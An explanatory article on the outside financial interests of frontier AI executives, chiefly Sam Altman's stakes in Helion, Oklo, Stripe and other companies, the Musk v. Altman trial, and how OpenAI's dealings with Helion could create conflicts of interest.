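# Outside investments and indirect financial interests of frontier AI executives

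## What is an outside financial interest, and how could it affect an AI executive's judgement?

Frontier AI laboratories, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their executives decide how fast to build new models and how long to test them, and governments listen to what they say about the dangers. Some of these executives also have money in many other businesses. Shares or share-like rights in the company an executive runs are direct equity, while a stake in any other company is an outside interest. Many outside interests have nothing to do with AI, but some are in companies that sell electricity, chips or software to the laboratories, and the value of those stakes depends partly on how much the laboratories spend.

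The fullest public evidence concerns Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. He holds no direct equity in OpenAI. But a list lawyers showed in court in May 2026 valued his stakes in companies that had done business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). The largest was in Helion Energy, a startup trying to build a fusion power plant.

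A person can also gain or lose from a company without owning any of it directly, through a fund, a supplier or some other holding. This is called indirect exposure. An executive who owns a tenth of a fund that owns a twentieth of a chip maker in effect owns 0.5% of the chip maker, though the chip maker's own records list only the fund. A stake in a supplier works similarly. If a laboratory grows and buys more power, the power company's owners benefit even if they hold no shares in the laboratory.

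### How an outside stake gains value

A contract is the most direct way for an executive's decisions at a laboratory to raise the value of an outside stake. Suppose a laboratory agrees to buy electricity from a company that its chief executive partly owns. The power company can now borrow against its future revenue, and investors will pay more for its shares, so the executive's stake gains value. If the laboratory pays too much, the excess passes from its owners to the supplier's owners, and an executive who owns part of the supplier and none of the laboratory gains without sharing the loss. Even at a fair price, a large customer usually makes a supplier more valuable.

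An executive's investment in another company can also gain value when that company has no contract with the executive's laboratory. The AI buildout, meaning the construction of data centres, chips and power supply for AI models, raises demand across whole industries. A chip company that sells nothing to the laboratory might still double in value by selling to the laboratory's competitors. This kind of conflict is harder to police than a conflicted contract, for which the usual remedy is recusal, meaning that the executive steps aside from the decision. It is difficult to see how a chief executive could step aside from deciding how fast the laboratory should grow.

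News that a leading laboratory is interested in a startup's product can also raise the startup's valuation before the laboratory has signed or paid for anything. Startups raise money in rounds, and in each round investors set a price based on what they expect the company to become. If a round closes before the deal falls through, the higher valuation has already been recorded.

However the gain arises, the arithmetic is the same. For each holding, multiply the share that the executive owns by the change in the company's value, then add up the results:

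ΔW = s₁ × ΔV₁ + s₂ × ΔV₂ + … + sₙ × ΔVₙ

Here ΔW is the change in the executive's wealth, s is the fraction of a company they own, and ΔV is the change in that company's value. The table shows this calculation for an imaginary executive with three holdings. All the numbers are invented.

| Holding | Share owned | Company's value today | Company's change, fast buildout | Executive's change, fast buildout | Company's change, slowdown | Executive's change, slowdown |
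|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power startup | 20% | $5 billion | +$5 billion | +$1,000 million | −$3 billion | −$600 million |
| Chip maker | 2% | $20 billion | +$10 billion | +$200 million | −$10 billion | −$200 million |
| Payments firm | 1% | $50 billion | +$5 billion | +$50 million | −$5 billion | −$50 million |
| Total | | | | +$1,250 million | | −$850 million |

The portfolio is worth $1.9 billion today, but the $2.1 billion difference between the two outcomes is more useful because it measures how much the pace of the buildout matters to this person financially. A holding's size is a poor guide to how much it contributes to that difference. The $500 million stake in the payments firm changes in value only a quarter as much as the $400 million stake in the chip maker, because the payments business depends less on AI.

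No executive controls the pace of the whole industry, so the $2.1 billion overstates what any one act could bring in. If a year of speeches and lobbying made the fast buildout one percentage point more likely and the slowdown one point less likely, the expected gain would be 1% of $2.1 billion, or $21 million. That is a large sum for most people, but only about 1% of what this executive already has. The estimate ignores taxes, limits on selling, and dilution when a company issues new stock. It also covers only outside holdings. Direct equity, pay and the wish to be first may also push the executive to favor the fast buildout, perhaps more strongly.

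### Conflict, decision and belief

Critics who object to holdings like these often do not make clear what they are alleging. The mildest claim is that the executive has a conflict of interest, meaning that a private interest could sway a judgement the executive owes to others, whether or not it does. Establishing this requires knowing what the executive owns and what the job involves. The claim is not an accusation of wrongdoing, because an executive whose conduct is impeccable can still have a serious conflict.

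A stronger claim is that the interest changed a decision. A conflict followed by a deal does not prove this, because the deal may have been the best one available, and an executive with no stake would then have signed it too. Useful evidence would include rival offers, the price, and records of who first proposed the deal and who was present when the company settled the terms.

A still stronger claim is that the interest changed a sincere belief. On this account, an executive concludes that fast progress is safe, or that the world needs far more computing power, and sincerely thinks that the evidence alone led there. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, in which people reach the conclusion they want to be true without noticing that the wish shaped their reasoning. This claim is much harder to test, because people also invest in things they already believe in. Altman first invested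 in Helion in 2015, according to Reuters's report of his testimony, and OpenAI was founded the same year. An early conviction about the future of technology could explain both the investment and the later optimism, without either having caused the other. Evidence that views shifted after a purchase, or a comparison between investors and equally informed people without such investments, would help separate the two explanations.

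Establishing one of these claims doesn't establish the others. An executive might steer a contract to his own company while knowing it was a bad deal, in which case his decision was corrupted but his beliefs were not. Another might have a badly skewed view of the risks that wouldn't show up in any single contract.

The claim about belief matters most to people who worry about catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower much of humanity. A self-serving energy contract costs a laboratory's owners money, but a mistaken belief about danger could affect everyone, because executives rely on their own reading of the evidence when they decide whether to delay a model or support a law. Outsiders cannot see much of that evidence. An executive who lies about the danger knows the truth and can still stop when the danger becomes obvious, and emails or former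 colleagues may expose the lie. One who has sincerely talked himself into optimism has no private doubts to act on and leaves no evidence of deceit for others to find.

Outside investments could bias an executive's estimate of the risk of a catastrophe, even one that would kill the executive too. Because no portfolio is worth dying for, executives are unlikely to knowingly trade everyone's safety for money. But fear of death protects less well against motivated reasoning, since someone who has come to think the risk is tiny does not feel that he is trading anything. This mechanism is plausible, but whether outside stakes actually affect AI executives this way is an empirical question.

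### The Musk v. Altman trial

Much of the public evidence comes from one lawsuit. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival called xAI, sued Altman, OpenAI and its president, Greg Brockman, in federal court on 5 August 2024. He alleged that they had breached a charitable trust by abandoning the nonprofit mission he had given $38 million to support, and had unjustly enriched themselves by doing so. He also accused Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, of aiding the breach. The defendants denied all the claims. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), the remedies at stake included the return of up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and the dismantling of the for-profit company. After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a nine-member jury took less than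 two hours on 18 May 2026 to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, so the cutoff dates were 5 August 2021 and 5 August 2022 respectively, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman week 3 analysis* (2026). Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that Musk argued the breach was complete only with Microsoft's 2023 investment, while OpenAI pointed to the creation of its for-profit arm in 2019. The verdict form had eight questions, according to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026). The jurors answered only those about timing, so they made no finding on whether anyone had misused a charity. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed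 the claims. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reported that Musk had announced an appeal.

Altman's outside holdings were a secondary issue in the trial. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* described how Musk's lawyers tried to undermine Altman's credibility during cross-examination, partly by going through OpenAI's dealings with companies he part-owns. The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether Altman engaged in self-dealing.

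Musk, who had interests of his own, asked the judge to keep evidence about xAI's business out of the trial, and she largely refused. Musk's "credibility and potential financial incentives are directly at issue", she wrote in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In the same order she let Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, give his opinion that AI companies have very strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can) despite the safety risks. Russell's opinion concerned the incentives of companies and governments, though, and does not establish how an individual executive's portfolio affects that executive's beliefs.

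### How holdings become known

Executives of private companies have no general duty to publish their investments, so outsiders piece them together from several kinds of record. The most dependable is the prospectus, the document that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public. The company must disclose related-party transactions, which are deals with its own executives, directors or large owners, or with firms tied to them, but it need not list everything else that its chief executive owns. Sometimes an executive's holdings appear in another company's filings. When the online forum Reddit went public in 2024, SEC filings showed that Altman's holdings in it were worth more than $600 million. OpenAI submitted its own paperwork confidentially in June 2026 (Grinstein, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*), which lets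 the SEC review a draft before the public can read it.

Court exhibits can reveal more about private holdings, since a judge can order people to hand over documents. The Musk trial produced hundreds of exhibits and 11 days of live testimony, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. But lawyers choose exhibits to win a case. The list of Altman's stakes covered nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. A stake in a power or chip company that had never dealt with OpenAI would not be on it, even though a faster buildout could raise its value just as much.

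Altman told the court that he had recused himself from key discussions with companies in which he had invested. Testimony is given under oath and open to hostile questioning, and the court streamed the audio live to the public. But Altman is an interested party, so his account would be stronger if board minutes or others in the room confirmed it.

Journalists can find things that no one has put in a filing or said under oath, but often from sources readers cannot assess. Gonzalez Rogers excluded a *Wall Street Journal* article about Altman's brief removal from OpenAI in 2023 as hearsay, because no witness had written it and could be questioned about it. She allowed testimony about an article in *The Economist* written by two former OpenAI directors who were witnesses. Excluding the *Journal* article did not imply that it was inaccurate. The same rules kept out the findings of a law firm's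 investigation into Altman's dismissal, so the trial record is also missing some relevant material.

Even a complete list of holdings would leave their value uncertain. Shares in a public company have a market price every trading day, but the fair market value of a private stake is an estimate of what it would sell for, usually based on the company's last funding round. If investors pay $100 million for 5% of a startup, the startup is nominally worth $2 billion, although nobody has tested whether a buyer exists for the other 95%. New investors also often receive rights that older shares lack, such as getting their money back first if the company fails, so the price they pay can overstate what the older shares are worth. Valuations also go out of date. The values on Altman's list were for 31 December 2025, more than four months before the jury saw them.

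An error in a stake's valuation changes the size of the incentive more than its direction. An executive whose stake is worth half the reported figure still gains when the company does. But the error can be large when the value depends almost entirely on expectations. Helion has no revenue, and private investors have valued it at $5.4 billion. Altman's $1.7 billion stake in Helion makes up most of the list's total, so most of that total depends on what investors expect a fusion plant to earn one day.

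## What does Sam Altman own outside OpenAI?

Helion is one of several hundred companies Altman has backed. He began investing before OpenAI existed, and his investing grew out of Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley accelerator that gives very young companies a little money and advice in return for shares. Altman joined its first group of founders in 2005 with a location-sharing startup called Loopt, which was a relative flop and eventually sold for little more than it had raised, according to Massa and Galpotthawela (2024), in *OpenAI's $86 billion valuation isn't even part of Sam Altman's fortune*. The founders of Reddit were in the same group, and Altman later became one of Reddit's largest shareholders. He was president of Y Combinator from 2014 until 2019, when he left to run OpenAI. The job let him see promising startups early, and he invested in several of the best known, including the grocery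 delivery company Instacart.

Altman had already set up a venture firm, Hydrazine Capital, with his brother Jack in 2012. Its first fund was $21 million, according to the Wikipedia article *Sam Altman*. Most of the money came from his mentor, the investor Peter Thiel, and some came from the $5 million Altman had made on Loopt. Altman put three quarters of the fund into Y Combinator companies. He also started Apollo Projects, which backs more speculative "moonshots", with Jack and their brother Max. In The Information's *Sam Altman's Tangle of Investments*, Natasha Mascarenhas put his total at around 400 investments over about a decade.

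### Whose money is it?

Hydrazine is now Altman's family office, a private firm that manages one person's or family's investments, but it has also managed money for others. *Sam Altman quietly got $75M from the University of Michigan* (Mathews, 2023) shows, based on a public records request, that the university's endowment put $105 million into Hydrazine's second fund and $75 million into its fourth. Altman launched the fourth fund in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, and Michigan was its only outside investor. The endowment also put $18.7 million into Apollo Projects. The two Hydrazine investments were among the largest the endowment had ever made in venture funds, while it put $15.3 million into a $1.5 billion fund run by Andreessen Horowitz, a far bigger firm.

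Outside money makes it harder to work out what Altman himself stands to gain. A venture fund's manager usually keeps part of the outside investors' profit, often about 20%, as well as the return on his own money. If a university put $75 million and the manager $25 million into a fund that then doubled in value, the manager would make $25 million on his own share and, at 20%, another $15 million from the university's profit. He would receive 40% of the gain after supplying 25% of the money. Altman and Hydrazine declined to give Mathews further details about the fund, so outsiders can't calculate Altman's share of its gains.

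Altman has also had obligations to investors whose money he manages while running OpenAI. The Michigan endowment is both a client of his and, through a direct investment, a part-owner of OpenAI. An OpenAI spokeswoman told Mathews that Altman spent only a small fraction of his time investing and kept the board informed.

Altman also put $375 million into Helion in 2021, his largest startup investment at that point, and $180 million into Retro Biosciences, which is trying to lengthen healthy human life. He told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that he had put "all my liquid net worth" into the two companies. With that much money in two companies, the other 398 in his portfolio would do little to protect him if either failed.

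### How much is it worth?

Bloomberg's first estimate of Altman's fortune, made in March 2024, was at least $2 billion. Massa and Galpotthawela reported that about $1.2 billion of this was in Hydrazine funds and $434 million in Apollo Projects, based on regulatory filings and Bloomberg's own estimates. The figure left out private companies that do not disclose the size of his stake, such as Neuralink, Musk's brain implant company.

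*The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI's Sam Altman Rich* (Jin, Dotan and Hagey, 2024), published in the *Wall Street Journal* in June 2024, gave a higher figure. It used company filings and the reporters' own research to value the holdings Altman controls at $2.8 billion or more as of early that year. Control is broader than ownership, so the figure could include other people's money in his funds and shares he bought with loans. The article also reported that he and his funds had invested in more than 400 companies, a count that came from Altman himself.

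Fortune (2025) put Altman's net worth at $1.9 billion in August 2025, and by May 2026 Reuters was citing a Forbes estimate of $4 billion. Taken together with earlier estimates, these figures imply that he lost a third of his fortune in about a year, then doubled the rest in nine months. Some of that movement may be real, but much of it probably comes from differences in method. For instance, a net worth figure should subtract debts, while a count of holdings does not. The figures are better treated as separate, incomplete estimates of a mostly private portfolio.

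The *Journal* returned to the subject in June 2026 and identified more than 80 companies. At least ten of them had struck deals with OpenAI or were negotiating with it, according to a Chinese-language summary, 新智元's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026). The summary is openly hostile to Altman, so its figures are more useful than its descriptions of him. The earlier count of 400 was Altman's recollection of every investment that he and his funds had made, while the newer count covers only what reporters could trace, so the drop does not show that he sold the rest.

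The court exhibit from the Musk trial is narrower than any of these but more precise. It covers nine companies, and Reuters gave end-of-2025 values for four of them.

| Company | Business | Value of Altman's stake |
|---|---|---|
| Helion Energy | Fusion power | $1.7 billion |
| Stripe | Payments software | $633 million |
| Retro Biosciences | Treatments for ageing | $258 million |
| Cerebras | AI chips | $3.2 million (reports differ) |
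| Degree, known as Lattice | Software for managing staff | Not reported |
| Humane | AI devices | Not reported |
| Software Applications | AI software | Not reported |
| Trialspark, now Formation Bio | Drug development with AI | Not reported |
| Reddit | Online forum | Sold by the end of 2025 |

The four reported values add up to about $2.59 billion, and Helion accounts for 66% of that. Reuters reported a Cerebras stake of $3.2 million, while other press accounts have put it at around $30 million. Cerebras went public in 2026, and 新智元 reported that Altman's stake had grown more than sixfold since December 2025. That would turn $3.2 million into roughly $20 million, so growth over time does not obviously explain the difference. Even the higher figure would be under 2% of the Helion stake, so the discrepancy hardly affects the total. It matters more for estimating how much Altman stood to gain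 from OpenAI's purchases of Cerebras computing power.

The exhibit's largest figure, for Altman's stake in Helion, was out of date within weeks of the trial. Helion raised $465 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $15.5 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Fusion power startup Helion valued at $15.5B in $465M funding round*), almost three times its previous valuation. According to 新智元, the *Journal*'s survey put Altman's stake after the round at $4.1 billion or more.

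The old and new figures are roughly consistent and suggest that Altman owns between a quarter and a third of Helion. A $1.7 billion stake in a $5.4 billion company implies that he owned about 31%, and $4.1 billion out of $15.5 billion implies at least 26%, though both percentages are rough. He gained at least $2.4 billion on paper in about six months, which is more than Bloomberg's minimum estimate of his whole fortune in 2024. His Helion stake alone is now worth more than Forbes had estimated for everything he owned.

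If the other stakes on the list are still worth what they were in December, Helion now makes up about 82% of the reported total. Altman still held shares in Helion in October 2026, when the US government was planning to invest $175 million in the company (Stenlund, 2026, *USA går in med miljarder i Sam Altmans kärnfusionsbolag*).

### Which holdings depend on the AI buildout?

Altman has the most to gain from a faster AI buildout through his investments in energy. He first backed the fusion company Helion years before data centres strained the power supply, and fusion would be valuable even without AI. But Helion's first announced customer was Microsoft, which wants electricity as it builds data centres, and investors are pricing Helion partly on how much power they expect such buyers to need. A long slowdown in AI would weaken the case for investing in Helion even if its fusion technology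 worked.

His job at OpenAI also overlaps with Helion's business. Altman acknowledged at the trial that he spent "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power, GeekWire reported, and for years he did this while chairing Helion's board. In November 2023, well before the trial, corporate governance lawyer Mark Molumphy told Latitude Media that the Helion investment raised a "host of possible issues" because Microsoft was both OpenAI's main backer and Helion's customer. He added that such overlapping interests are a very big problem across Silicon Valley, not just with Altman.

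Altman also invested early in Oklo, which is developing small nuclear plants that use fission, the process used in existing reactors. In May 2024 he helped take Oklo public through AltC Acquisition Corp, a shell company that raised money on the stock market to merge with a private business. He chaired Oklo until April 2025. Dalton (2025), in *Sam Altman Steps Down As Chair Of Nuclear Startup Oklo*, reported that Altman left to avoid a conflict of interest before Oklo and OpenAI discussed a supply agreement. Altman was less specific in a statement published by Oklo, saying that the company was exploring partnerships to supply clean energy, particularly for AI, and that this was the right time to leave.

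Leaving Oklo's board removed only part of Altman's conflict of interest. A chairman has a legal duty to act in the company's interest, so Altman would have owed loyalty to both sides if he had represented OpenAI in talks with Oklo. His resignation ended that duty to Oklo, but he kept his shares, as the news site AiNews reported in *Sam Altman Steps Down as Oklo Chairman*, so he could still profit from a contract that was good for Oklo. Oklo's shares fell by more than 11% in after-hours trading when the company announced his exit. Investors seem to have seen it as bad news, even though it removed an obstacle to a deal with OpenAI. It is unclear whether he has sold any Oklo shares since then.

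A third energy company, Exowatt, depends on the buildout more clearly than the other two, because it was founded to meet data centres' power needs. Jin and colleagues reported that Altman had invested in it but did not give the amount.

Cerebras is the chip investment most clearly tied to AI, because it sells hardware for AI computing and its sales rise and fall with spending on data centres. Unless the reported values are badly wrong, though, Altman's stake is too small to matter much compared with his stake in Helion. The rocket company Stoke Space has a weaker and more speculative link to AI. Altman reportedly holds shares in it through Hydrazine, and in 2025 he proposed that OpenAI buy Stoke or take a controlling stake. The plan included building data centres in space, according to Business Today (2026). If that ever became practical, launch companies would become suppliers to the AI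 industry. For now, Stoke's value depends mostly on launching satellites and other ordinary cargo.

Some of Altman's other companies depend more directly on people using AI than on the construction of data centres. He co-founded World, originally Worldcoin, which *Sam Altman is plowing ahead with nuclear fusion* (Mollman, 2023) describes as a crypto startup involving eye scans. The scans are meant to prove that an online account belongs to a real person. They become more useful as AI gets better at imitating people, and existing models may already be good enough to create the demand. A halt to new data centres might therefore hurt World much less than Exowatt. Apex Security, in which Altman invested in 2023, set out to protect companies that use products like ChatGPT, so its market also grows with AI use, as does the market for Humane's AI devices. Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded to connect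 brains and computers, is harder to place because its success depends at least as much on neuroscience and medical approval as on AI.

Much of the rest has little to do with the buildout. Stripe processes payments, Lattice sells personnel software, and Airbnb, another early investment, lets people rent out their homes. AI may change all three businesses, but none depends on an AI lab building quickly. Retro and Formation Bio could benefit if AI speeds up drug research, though their value still depends on whether treatments work in patients. A stake in any of these companies can still create a conflict if the company signs a contract with OpenAI, which is why several are on the court's list.

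The balance between these groups has changed since 2024. Altman has sold his Reddit stake, which was one of his biggest holdings and worth $754 million in May 2024 by the *Journal*'s count, while his Helion stake has more than doubled in value. As a result, a larger part of his known wealth now depends on demand for electricity, and so on the pace of AI. He may not have planned this, since Helion's price rose because other investors paid more for it.

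### The loan

Altman has bought some of his stakes with borrowed money. Jin and colleagues reported that he had drawn on a line of credit from JPMorgan Chase, his longtime personal bank, to put hundreds of millions of dollars more into private companies. He has reportedly pledged startup shares as collateral, which the bank can claim if he does not repay. Jin and colleagues described pledging such shares as rare among venture investors, because so many young companies fail.

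Borrowing magnifies both gains and losses. If A is the value of an investor's assets and D is the debt, the investor's net worth is A − D. When the assets change in value by a fraction r, the debt stays the same, so net worth changes by:

r × A / (A − D)

Take an invented investor who owns $1 billion of startup shares, borrows $500 million and buys more. The assets are now worth $1.5 billion and net worth is still $1 billion, so every percentage change in the shares is multiplied by 1.5. If they rise by 50%, the investor's net worth rises by 75%, to $1.75 billion. If they fall by 50%, it falls by 75%, to $250 million, and a fall of two thirds wipes it out. (Interest would make all of these outcomes slightly worse.)

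The collateral adds a second kind of pressure. Lenders usually cap a loan at some fraction of what the pledged shares are worth. Suppose the cap is half, and the investor has pledged all $1.5 billion of shares. The $500 million loan is then well within the $750 million limit. If the shares drop to $900 million, the limit drops to $450 million, and the investor must quickly find $50 million in cash or pledge something else. A bad funding round may therefore force a borrower to sell shares that an owner without debts could keep, and shares in a private startup are hard to sell quickly. Altman could not cover such a demand from his OpenAI pay, which Fortune put at $76,001 a year, so he would have to use his other assets.

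When a startup raises money at a higher valuation, a shareholder can often borrow more against the same shares and invest the proceeds elsewhere without selling anything, even if the startup has yet to earn any money. This gives a borrower a stronger reason to care about the price set in the next funding round, and about any news that might affect it, than an investor with the same shares and no loan.

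How strongly this applies to Altman depends on how much he still owes, the bank's lending limit and which shares he has pledged, none of which is public. If the collateral is mostly Stripe shares, a slowdown in AI might barely affect the loan. If it includes Helion shares, the June funding round could have greatly increased what he can borrow, but if expectations for AI power demand collapsed, he could owe cash just when his largest asset was hardest to sell.

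## How did OpenAI come to do business with Helion?

Helion is trying to generate electricity by fusing atomic nuclei, the process that powers the Sun. It has raised about $1.5 billion since its founding in 2013, according to *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round* (Mathur, 2026). It has no revenue, and no company has yet shown that fusion can produce commercially viable power. Helion runs a test machine called Polaris in Everett, Washington, and is building its first power plant, Orion, elsewhere in the state. Orion is supposed to produce 50 megawatts.

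Polaris is a long cylinder. Fuel enters at both ends and becomes plasma, a gas of charged particles. Magnets shape the plasma into two rings, and the machine fires them at each other. A magnetic field squeezes the rings where they collide until some of the nuclei fuse. As Deutscher explains, the fusion reactions change the magnetic field, and that change produces an electric current. Helion therefore hopes to do without the turbines that other fusion designs need. The fuel has two drawbacks. It is partly helium-3, a form of helium so rare that Helion plans to make its own, and it has to get much hotter than the fuel in other reactors.

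Some physicists doubt that the design can work. *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) describes two critical papers from that year. In one, Timothée Nicolas argued that a reactor like Polaris probably wouldn't produce enough fusion energy to make up for its losses. In the other, Karl Lackner found that the nuclei in a working power plant probably wouldn't stay much hotter than the electrons around them, as Helion assumes they will. Helion has replied that its machine recovers electrical energy far more efficiently than older estimates suggest, and can do so before the nuclei cool. Nicolas told Neuhauser that he is on the pessimistic side about every company's fusion reactor, so other physicists may be more hopeful.

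AI companies want cheap electricity because training and running models in data centres uses so much of it. If they can't get enough power, they can't run all the chips they could otherwise buy. In May 2023, when Altman was both OpenAI's chief executive and Helion's chairman, he said in an interview that Mollman quoted that building the most capable system possible takes "high amounts of energy", and that AI might in turn help fusion arrive sooner. He called intelligence and energy "the two most important inputs in the whole economy".

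### From Y Combinator to the first agreement

Altman testified that he first invested in Helion in 2015 and that he was friends with its founders. Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reports instead that he has been a shareholder since 2014. Helion's founders joined Y Combinator in 2014, while Altman was running it, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The 2014 date may therefore refer to Y Combinator's stake and the 2015 date to Altman's own investment.

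Altman was Helion's chairman for about 11 years, starting in 2015. David Kirtley, Helion's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that Altman concentrated on the long-term vision and would ask, "How do we move faster?" In 2021, when he had been running OpenAI for two years, Altman invested $375 million in Helion as part of a $500 million funding round.

In late 2022 Altman asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal, according to Reuters's account of his testimony. He was then chief executive of OpenAI and chairman of Helion, its potential supplier. His request came several months before Helion announced Microsoft as its first customer, so OpenAI's interest in Helion did not begin with Microsoft's example.

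Microsoft agreed in May 2023 to buy electricity from Helion's first plant, starting by 2028. Fortune (2023) reported that Robert Rosner, a physicist at the University of Chicago, called the agreement "the most audacious thing I've ever heard". Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the company would not have signed without some optimism about the engineering. But Microsoft agreed to buy the power only if the project succeeds, as GeekWire noted, so it may have risked little by signing. The steelmaker Nucor also agreed that year to develop a 500-megawatt fusion plant with Helion.

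OpenAI signed its first agreement with Helion in 2024. Altman told the court that the agreement gave OpenAI "the opportunity" to buy power in the future, and 新智元's summary of the *Journal*'s June 2026 investigation describes it as non-binding. According to 新智元, Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, testified that fusion was a speculative technology and that the agreement made little sense to her. Zilis has children with Musk and was not a neutral witness, but her point about the technology can be judged separately.

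In January 2025, investors put another $425 million into Helion at a valuation of $5.4 billion. Altman took part in that round too, according to GeekWire, so he added to his investment after OpenAI had become a potential customer.

SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, has also backed Helion. According to Business Today's summary, Altman asked SoftBank to invest in Helion while SoftBank was finalising a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's chief executive, handled the Helion deal personally, which surprised some of his staff. The summary does not date the deal, but SoftBank's Vision Fund 2 was already a backer by the June 2026 round, so it probably invested in the January 2025 round.

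This episode raises a different problem from a contract between OpenAI and Helion. SoftBank wanted to own part of OpenAI, which gave it a reason unrelated to fusion to agree when OpenAI's chief executive asked for a favour that would help his own investment. Son may have liked Helion on its merits, and there is no evidence that Altman made one deal depend on the other. It would not have helped if Altman had recused himself from OpenAI's dealings with Helion, because OpenAI was not a party to SoftBank's investment.

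### The proposal that OpenAI invest

Altman later proposed that OpenAI invest in Helion, supplying roughly half of the approximately $1 billion the company hoped to raise. Helion was running low on cash and had fallen behind on its promises to demonstrate a breakthrough, according to Business Today. The deal would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its January 2025 valuation.

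OpenAI employees who reviewed the proposal doubted that Helion's technology would work. Some avoided the internal chat channel for discussing the proposal because they worried their messages might end up in court. The House Oversight Committee (2026) later cited the proposal and the employees' unease in a letter asking Altman for OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies.

OpenAI declined to invest. Its $500 million would have bought only 1.4% of Helion at the proposed $35 billion valuation. At the $15.5 billion valuation that investors accepted a few months later, in June, the same shares would have been worth about $220 million, a paper loss of more than half. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Helion might have been worth more with $1 billion of new cash and OpenAI as a shareholder. Still, Helion could not get a valuation close to $35 billion after OpenAI declined. Business Today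 reported in April that Helion had cut its fundraising target to $250 million at a valuation of $15 billion.

### The second agreement and the June round

OpenAI made a second agreement with Helion in March 2026, for far more electricity. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on one unnamed source, described talks to guarantee OpenAI a share of Helion's output, initially 12.5%. OpenAI would get the equivalent of 5 gigawatts by 2030 and 50 gigawatts by 2035. Many conditions were still unsettled, including where Helion would build the plants. Business Today described the result as a right to buy up to 50 gigawatts by 2035, which would not commit OpenAI to buying it.

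These quantities are very large for a company that has never sold any power. Five gigawatts is 100 times the planned output of Orion, and 50 gigawatts is more than seven times the capacity of the Grand Coulee Dam, the largest hydroelectric plant in the United States. If 5 gigawatts were 12.5% of Helion's output in 2030, the company would have to produce 40 gigawatts in total, or as much as 800 Orions. The percentage may instead have been a minimum guarantee, with 5 gigawatts as a separate goal. Either way, the figures reflect Helion's hopes and are of little use for forecasting OpenAI's power supply.

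Altman left Helion's board that month. He said in a post on X that he would keep his financial interest in Helion and recuse himself from its negotiations with OpenAI, Reuters reported in March. Kirtley said the departure would allow the two companies to work together. The Next Web's *OpenAI is in talks to buy fusion energy from Helion* compared the departure to Altman's exit from Oklo the year before.

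The agreement was useful to Helion even though OpenAI had bought nothing. Helion cited it in conversations with potential investors, according to Business Today's summary. The June round raised nearly twice the reduced target, at a valuation of $15.5 billion including the new money. Thrive Capital, an investment firm that also has a large stake in OpenAI, led the round. Thrive could gain if a deal between the companies helped either of them, so the price it paid is weaker evidence of Helion's value than the same price from an investor with no stake in OpenAI. Lux Capital, Lightspeed and Bill Ford, the executive chair of Ford Motor, also invested.

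Helion's timetable has slipped since then. Neuhauser reported in September that the company had removed a prediction from its website that Orion would produce electricity by 2028, and now promises only "initial operations" that year. Jackie Siebens, Helion's public affairs director, told a conference that the plant would "in no universe" reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028. An executive said it would reach full power no earlier than 2029 or 2030. According to Siebens, the Microsoft contract requires Orion to connect to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028, but it is unclear whether that means supplying electricity.

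Helion has also lowered its goal for Polaris. It originally expected the machine to demonstrate net electricity, meaning that it would produce more than it consumes, as early as 2024. Helion now aims only to show that the machine can turn some fusion energy into electricity, and says the term "net electricity" caused confusion.

Helion still raised another $35 million in September, bringing its June round to $500 million (Stiffler, *Helion funding round grows to $500M*, 2026). The latest planned investment is $175 million from the federal government, announced in October. The money would help Helion develop American-made chips that can handle the large electrical pulses its machines need (Stiffler, *Fusion startup Helion lines up potential $175M CHIPS award*, 2026). Stenlund reported that the government would receive nonvoting shares in return.

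### What is Altman's stake worth?

Reuters reported that Altman's Helion stake was worth $1.7 billion, rounded from about $1.65 billion, or 30.6% of the company at the time. Altman confirmed in court that he owned roughly a third. A 30.6% stake would be worth $4.7 billion if the company were valued at $15.5 billion, and $10.7 billion if it were valued at $35 billion.

Those two figures are slightly too high because they ignore dilution. A company that raises money usually does so by issuing new shares. Existing shareholders keep the shares they have, but each now owns a smaller fraction of the company. If a company raises an amount I at a valuation V that includes the new money, a shareholder who doesn't buy any of the new shares goes from a fraction s to:

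s × (1 − I / V)

In June, Helion raised $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion, including the new money, so the new investors got 3% of the company. Altman's share would have fallen from 30.6% to about 29.6%, worth $4.6 billion. The table shows the same calculation for the rejected proposal, assuming that Helion would have raised the full $1 billion and that the $35 billion valuation included it.

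| Helion's valuation | Value of an unchanged 30.6% share | Value after dilution in that round |
|---|---|---|
| $5.4 billion (January 2025) | $1.65 billion | Already included |
| $15.5 billion (June 2026) | $4.7 billion | $4.6 billion |
| $35 billion (proposed) | $10.7 billion | $10.4 billion |

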